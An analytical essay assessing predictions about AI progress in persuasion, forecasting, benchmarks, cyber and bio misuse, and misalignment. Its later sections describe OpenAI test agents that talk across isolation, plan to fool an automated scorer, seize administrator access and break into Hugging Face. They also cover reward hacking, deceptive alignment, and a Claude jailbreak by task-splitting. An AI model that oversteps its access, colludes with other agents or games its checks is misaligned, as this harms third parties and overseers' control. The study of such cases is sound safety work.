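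Both sides can cite this result. At human speed, AI had no special skill at persuasion, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superhuman minds. But they also say that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and here speed was enough for AI to beat world champions. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, which also stopped debaters from pasting in prepared facts. A team that could paste from a good file of arguments might have done better, though it would still have had to find the right passage in each conversation.

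### Whether a donation is against self-interest

In the fourth experiment, AI and 18 canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of evidence. In an earlier evaluation, AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in their essay that people often donate voluntarily. The objection is even stronger when the donation is only £1. A donor loses a little money but helps a cause she may well value, whereas someone who tells a stranger her bank password gets nothing she wants. The experiment therefore does not refute their prediction.

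But the prediction covers only part of the danger. People who fall for a fraud usually believe something false, such as that the caller works for their bank, and don't realize they are acting against their own interest. Participants in the policy experiments were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. An AI might therefore get people to harm themselves by misleading them about what is in their interest. It is unclear how far this result applies to the people who oversee AI, because a trained supervisor who can check facts with colleagues should be harder to mislead than a paid survey participant.

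When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. Judging by these figures, one conversation does little lasting damage, but many people talk to chatbots every day, and the experiments did not test repeated persuasion by the same AI.

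### AI against the best forecasters

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus outscored AI systems in four consecutive quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 11 points in the first and 20 in the last. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who forecast things like the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

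The Cup is still a weak test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Its human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters, its questions cover much more than geopolitics, and its forecasts reach only about four months ahead. It also rewards entrants for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which favours a program that can answer every question early and update its forecasts without tiring.

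The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with people more directly. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that scores AI systems and superforecasters on questions about future events. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. This is evidence that the two are close in accuracy, but not that AI is better.

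The human forecasts in that comparison are also old. Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the institute last collected their forecasts in July 2024, from individuals working largely alone. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells their forecasts. But teams did better than individuals in its own research programme's randomised trials, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is particularly about teams. The institute acknowledges that its statistical link between 2024 and the present grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

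Good Judgment also asks whether AI systems make their own forecasts or copy market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. The test gives AI systems that price, and one older model's forecasts matched the prices almost perfectly. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the price and none reliably beat it. That includes the superforecasters, so the price is hard for anyone to beat.

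Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI only matched the market, while superforecasters have consistently beaten it. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but routinely forecasting 100% is risky. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 100% does better on average than one of 90% only when the event is more than 95% likely, and a single decision can't show whether this cut was that likely.

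Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI would have to do meaningfully better than trained people to refute it, and the evidence shows that the two are roughly equal. Their reasoning looks weaker, because speed seems to matter in forecasting as well as in chess and text debates. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen explains in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because they don't have time for that much analysis.

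AI does worse on some questions that matter more to governments, such as conditional questions. These ask how one event would change the chance of another, for example how a change in police funding would affect crime. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), researchers found about a year earlier that AI was significantly worse at these, and experts think it still trails the best superforecasters.

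### How much room is left

If human forecasters are already near the limit, AI forecasting should now level off. The prediction-market researcher Daniel Reeves expects this, partly because a 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that leagues deliberately make sport unpredictable, such as by capping team spending on players. Markets improved the Brier score for sport by 0.04 compared with guessing 50% every time, while Metaculus professionals improve theirs by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions.

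That would leave the professionals with an average score of about 0.12, part of which is due to chance. Alexander uses analogies, such as the gap between chess programs and human champions, to guess how much of that score AI could remove. He estimates that if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. He calls some of the figures behind this napkin maths, and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

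A lead of that size would be worth a lot of money to a trader, but it would not let an AI predict most of the events that surprise everyone else. It also might not settle the disagreement between the two camps, because Narayanan and Kapoor never said how large a lead would be meaningful.

### Benchmarks

In their joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, both camps also predicted that AI would soon saturate most existing benchmarks, meaning it would match or beat human experts on every task in them. They considered it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would do this on all the ability tests that AI companies reported for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and even on ARC-AGI-3, which had not yet been released.

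AI has improved quickly at advanced mathematics. In July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and that the benchmark's publisher, Epoch AI, then declared the tier saturated.

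ARC-AGI-3 places a player in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best AI score at 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), also from the foundation, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's memory. So whether AI has saturated ARC-AGI-3 depends on how much of the harness counts as part of the AI.

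Top scores on a benchmark would not show that AI can do the corresponding job, just as GPT-4's bar exam score did not show that it could practise law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that scores differ from usefulness but considers the gap smaller than they do, and it treats some tests of AI research as important evidence.

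Benchmarks can also contain errors. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI checked 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. At least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model could only have scored 100% on the benchmark by reproducing some of the mistakes. Both camps expected saturation, so the high scores of 2026 don't show which camp is right, though both may have expected such scores to come later than they did.

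### Simple tasks and new science

The joint statement also says that none of its authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but will not send a client to London by accident. An AI could do well on average and still make that sort of mistake, because unusual situations are so varied. If it got 99% of bookings right, a company that made 1,000 bookings a week would still have ten failures a week.

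There are signs of this unevenness. Telling the Future notes that forecasting agents that rival skilled humans sometimes cannot read web pages that any person can. METR's time horizons also shrink sharply when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. But the prediction is only that failure would be unsurprising, so even an AI that booked every flight perfectly would not quite refute it.

The joint statement makes a firmer prediction about science, that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that they include a new result on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, and a claimed proof of a special case of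 the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For those, mathematicians mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, and that the result is new and worth having. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and checking hundreds of them by hand will take time.

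If even a modest share of the results hold up, the prediction will probably have failed more than two years early, at least for those who count mathematics as science. Both camps made it, but its failure would be more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the *AI 2027* camp had only "barely" agreed with the timetable that included it. Narayanan and Kapoor could still point out that mathematicians need no patients, laboratories or permits, so success in mathematics does not remove the outside limits their argument mostly rests on.

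## Misuse in computer security and biology

Laboratory work, permits and cautious customers slow down people who want to use AI for science or business much more than they slow down someone who wants to use it to break into a hospital's network.

### Marginal risk and the offence-defence balance

Marginal risk is the harm AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a chatbot explains how to pick a lock no better than a library book does, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to models with published parameters in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and concluded that existing research was not good enough to show how much risk such models added.

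The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat covers who wants to do harm and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses they can use, and consequence is the resulting damage. Nobody can measure these in units, but the formula shows why an attacker's new ability doesn't by itself determine how much the risk changes. If AI doubles the threat and changes nothing else, the risk doubles, but if defenders also use AI to halve the vulnerability, the risk stays the same.

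The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to judge AI by this balance in each field, not by its offensive abilities alone. They also think investing in defence can shift the balance.

### Why attackers do not have to wait

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption by firms gives no protection against attackers, who have no organisation to change. Attackers can also use software that fails 95% of the time, which a hospital could not. If an automated attack works on 5% of targets and a criminal tries 100, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. But AI may not help much with attackers' other bottlenecks, such as collecting a ransom without getting caught.

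Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to refuse harmful requests will always be a brittle defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. Someone trying to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model to summarise her public posts, and then to write a friendly email that mentions her hobbies. A marketing department could make both requests. Only the attacker knows what the email is for, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences at later stages of an attack, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

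### Bug-finding tools that ended up helping defenders

Most break-ins exploit a software flaw, and programs have found such flaws automatically for decades. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would reach each part of the code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these tools have been "superhuman" for years, since they search on a scale no person could match, and that anyone can download them for free.

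Yet these tools came to be used mainly for defence. Organisations that protect software paid for much of their development, and defenders could use the tools better because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask why language models, which add to these tools, should need exceptional government action when the tools did not.

When worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the upper hand for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

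The comparison with fuzzers is limited because a fuzzer does only part of an attacker's work. It may report that a program crashes, but an expert still has to decide whether the crash is useful, write code that exploits it, and find a way from one computer to the rest of the network. Such experts are scarce, which has limited the number of serious attacks. If an AI agent can do all of this, it removes that limit.

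### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network to test how far AI agents could get in a cyberattack. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

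AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed the simulated company attack in six of ten attempts. That version also completed AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to give precise rates, but small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to complete the attack 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to complete it 60% of the time.

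The same arithmetic helps defenders. A security team with a 5% chance of catching an intruder at each step would stop about four in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But in AISI's simulated company, nobody was watching the network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it had network access from the start. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once it has network access, but that the test doesn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

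AISI also estimates models' 80% time horizons, the measure METR uses, for security tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

These doubling times are rough. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the best models well. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

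More computing power also makes AI agents better at cyber attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, finds that each multiplication of the computing budget brings a similar gain, with no sign of levelling off. Drew Breunig concludes in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. A bank may manage that, but a school probably won't. However, one careful search of a widely used program protects everyone who installs the resulting fix, so the school doesn't have to pay for all of its own defence.

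### Attacks outside the laboratory

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each attack.

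The attackers got past Claude's training by splitting the operation into tasks that looked harmless and by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Narayanan and Kapoor had described this weakness seven months earlier. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for others to verify its account.

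Other companies have since reported similar attacks. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) summarises November 2026 findings from Google and its security firm Mandiant that attackers have started letting AI agents carry out whole stages of live break-ins. In at least one operation, an agent turns newly released security fixes into working attacks without human help.

OpenAI's risk ratings for its models rose quickly that year. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in computer security, its first launch at that level. In September, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level, as *Path to Astra* explains. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework reserves that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Such systems are much harder targets than AISI's undefended company. But the rating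 is OpenAI's own judgement, and a company might choose a high rating out of caution or to advertise the model's power. OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

These are all either cases of people using AI to attack or ratings of how well people could do so. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to, which was a failure of control rather than misuse.

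According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe, even though the model matches Mythos Preview on a range of security tests. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about slower harm, since attackers need time to build AI into their operations and victims may take months to notice a break-in.

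### What early access has achieved

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public at first. In April 2026, it started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. At the launch, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

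Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced about 150 more members, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. By August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), business customers could have the newer Mythos 5 scan their code and receive its findings, but could not use the model directly.

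Outsiders can check only the part of this work in which Anthropic searches open-source software. Anyone may read and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which on 2 November 2026 were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
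| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Of the reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside review and may include false alarms. Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws. In May, some maintainers asked it to slow down.

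The security company VulnCheck is much less impressed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual flaws. Just 15 of those came after early September, while Claude found almost 12,000 more possible flaws in the same period. The maintainers of curl, a program that moves data across the internet, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor, and have yet to assess the other nine. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. He also found that Anthropic's totals did not match its own list. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier likewise complains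 that Anthropic asks people to trust it without giving details, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

VulnCheck's count leaves out what may be the largest benefit. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly fix flaws in their own products, and that these flaws never appear on Anthropic's list. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Hackaday credits AI tools in general, so Glasswing's share of the increase is unknown.

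Defenders also don't need the strongest model to benefit. When AISI tried several recent models on its own systems, every one found weaknesses worth fixing.

Somebody had already reported roughly 1,650 of the flaws on Anthropic's list, and VulnCheck treats these duplicates as a sign of wasted effort. They also point to a security risk. If different researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers can find them too, and a flaw that waits months for review is less likely to stay secret. Hackaday reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, has seen AI tools find a flaw that another researcher later discovered independently. The team now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

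So far, VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, or 0.45%. That rate is no lower than usual. The US government's list of exploited flaws contains around 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued worldwide in 2026, or 0.2%. The two figures come from different lists, though, and two cases are too few for a firm comparison. A low figure could also mean that Glasswing worked, if maintainers fixed the dangerous flaws before anyone could use them.

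### From a fix to a safe hospital

A software fix protects a hospital only after somebody installs it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which run public hospitals and other health services. Because the fix already existed, the trusts needed to update their computers, not find a better way to detect flaws.

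Even an organisation that knows about a fix can find it hard to install. Staff have to check that the update doesn't break the equipment that depends on the computer, and a hospital can't always switch that equipment off. Some devices stay in use for 20 years. In November 2026, the manufacturer SonicWall urged customers to replace one generation of its firewalls immediately, and replacing them takes money as well as time.

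Releasing a fix can also help attackers, because they can study what changed to find the original flaw. The operation that Google and Mandiant found shows that AI makes this faster. Suppose a hospital takes 60 days to install a fix and attackers need 30 days to develop an attack from it. The hospital is then exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 59 days, even though its software has no new flaws and its staff work as fast as before. The staff also have more to install when many fixes are released.

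The largest software companies may therefore become safer while the customers slowest to install security fixes become less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. Delays in installing fixes matter because attackers may soon have comparable models. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by four to seven months on security tasks.

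In computer security, the evidence shows that AI has enlarged an old risk. Attackers still exploit software flaws and careless employees, and the main remedies are still updates, access controls and monitoring. But one person can now use AI to do work that used to need a skilled team, and to do it faster than many victims respond, which supports the view that the threat is new. It is unclear how much this has increased total harm, because the best evidence is tests without defenders and a few company reports.

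### Why information is only one step towards a biological weapon

In biology, people worry that AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. AI models already know a great deal of biology. AISI found that frontier models do far better than people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% on the same set of questions. But AISI says knowledge alone falls far short of the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory.

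An attacker would also need materials that suppliers and governments control, specialised equipment, and skills that people mostly learn through practice. Biologists call these skills tacit knowledge because written instructions don't capture them. A person may follow a protocol exactly and still fail because she handles a sample badly or doesn't notice that something has gone wrong. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed, and it killed people with a chemical weapon instead.

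AI could still raise the risk by making just one step easier. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of people who try can write a workable plan, and that 2% of those can carry out everything that follows. Overall, 0.2% succeed. If AI raises the first figure to 50%, 1% succeed, so the risk is five times as large even though almost everyone still fails.

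That calculation assumes that people who needed AI to write their plan are as good in the laboratory as those who didn't. They are probably worse, so the true increase would be smaller, unless AI also helps with the practical work. AISI has found that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but measuring the marginal risk requires knowing how many would have succeeded without it.

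### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one that could use the internet and one that could also use AI models. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material.

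In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, a standard calculation gives a wide 95% interval, from about 0.2 to 2.8, for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making novices much less likely to succeed, making no difference, or almost tripling their chances. Hong and colleagues would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling.

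The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but this difference could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

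The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI models from mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists. It also suggests that a high score on biology questions shouldn't be treated as a measure of danger. But it can't rule out a modest increase in risk, which may matter when one success could start a pandemic.

The models tested are also out of date. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, which can work alone for much longer and may be better at spotting what went wrong in an experiment. People now have more practice using AI too. Such trials take months to run and publish, so their results will usually describe models that companies have already replaced.

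### Where Anthropic draws the line

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run a trial like this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons, but it added stronger protections because it could not rule this out.

In its June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed a higher threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

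This is consistent with the findings of Hong and colleagues, who studied novices, whose main difficulty may be handling samples and equipment. A well-funded group could hire people who already have those skills, and might benefit more from expert advice on planning and problem-solving. There are also fewer governments and large organisations than lone novices, and many have strong reasons not to release a disease that could infect their own people. Anthropic's judgement therefore does not show how much the probability of an attack has risen.

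The offence-defence balance is harder to restore in biology than in computing. A company can send a software fix around the world in a day, while developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months even in an emergency. However, defenders can intervene when an attacker tries to obtain physical materials. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic genetic material, tracking access to dangerous substances, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. These measures work whether the attacker learned from an AI, a textbook or a university course.

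In biology, the evidence is consistent with AI having increased an old risk by an unknown amount, but it does not yet show a new risk. The clearest sign of a new risk would be AI that can help people make weapons nobody has made before. Anthropic says its models have not reached that threshold.

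## AI systems that act outside their instructions

An AI system is misaligned when it departs from what its developer or user intended. Unlike a criminal's use of AI to break into a hospital's network, misalignment can lead to a break-in that nobody wanted. For years the usual examples were harmless, such as a program that circled for points instead of finishing a boat race. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into another company. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies.

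### Why training might produce the wrong goal

The argument that misalignment is a new kind of danger starts from how developers train models. Developers cannot write a goal directly into a model, so they reward results they can measure, and training strengthens whatever in the model led to the reward. But different goals can earn the same reward. A model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests might learn to write good code or only to pass tests. Nobody can see the difference until the model finds a way to pass with bad code. If that earns a reward too, more training will strengthen the cheating.

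Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say that rewarding an agent for a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing misalignment, and they want research into designs less prone to it. But they expect agents trained this way to be mostly useless outside games, and they expect unreliable systems to fail in unimportant uses first. They attribute this filtering to the way organisations generally adopt technology, not to luck.

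### Why many goals could lead to the same behaviour

The second premise is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of finishing a task with the access its user gave it and a 90% chance with an administrator's access, and that a supervisor has a 20% chance of stopping it before it finishes. If the agent stays within its limits, it succeeds 48% of the time. Taking the extra access raises this to 72%, and evading the supervisor as well raises it to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or making paperclips. An agent trained to finish its task would have reason to take the access and evade the supervisor, unless its training also taught it that some methods are out of bounds.

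Narayanan and Kapoor would limit what an AI agent can access rather than rely on its goals. They would apply least privilege, a computer security principle that gives each user only the access a job requires. They also want audits, monitoring, automatic stops and, where possible, reversible actions. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could monitor more capable ones. They don't want a person to approve every action, since people who approve thousands of actions stop reading them.

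These safeguards are outside the model, so they should work whatever its goals are. The AI Futures Project denies that such control is enough without alignment. The two sides disagree mainly about systems more capable than the people guarding them, and no such system exists to test.

### Why good test results might mean little

The third premise is that a capable system may behave well only while someone is testing it. If its goals differ from its developer's, and it can predict that bad behaviour in a test will lead to retraining, behaving well in the test serves its goals. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

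Suppose a model would misbehave in one real task out of 100, and its developer runs 1,000 tests. If the model can't distinguish tests from real use, the developer should see about ten cases of misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 20,000. If the model instead recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, it is just as dangerous in real use, but the developer should see only about one case and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

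Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They note that leading models have already shown some deception and that developers now routinely check for it. Developers have advantages over a deceptive model because they can examine its internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and put further defences between the model and anything valuable.

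That is a reasonable research programme, but it fits poorly with their comparison of catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid whose path astronomers had not yet measured. Observing an asteroid doesn't change its path, but models may behave differently when they detect a test. If they do, more testing won't necessarily show how large the risk is, and researchers will need evidence that doesn't depend on models behaving normally during tests.

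Even if all three premises are true, a catastrophe would also require that the system be able to defeat its safeguards and that people fail to learn from weaker systems first. The 2026 incidents are evidence about the premises and the safeguards, but not about superintelligence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a test of how well two models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers share AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that it did not intend to release. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Under the instructions, other methods would not count. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop customers using its models for hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead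 on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had begun communicating on an improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on the research model. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

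The agents attacked Hugging Face partly because many of them had tasks that nobody could do. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

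Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the flaws. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained that way. They started looking for ways to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

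The agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway, reasoning that the research would be useful to the other agents. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% took part. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

The agents ran their own code in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system. They obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Along the way, they misused an account at a second company and computing space rented by a customer of a third company. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

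Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

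### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had already received several warnings by then, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others. The table summarises OpenAI's own chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get online during training and began leaving one another notes | No response at the time is recorded |
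| 26 May | Got online without permission, again during training | An internal team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of a shared service during a test | Staff investigated an alarm and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the same service until it failed | Took it offline, fixed the flaw and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Found another way online and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
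| 19–21 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alarm, linked it to Hugging Face and announced the breach |

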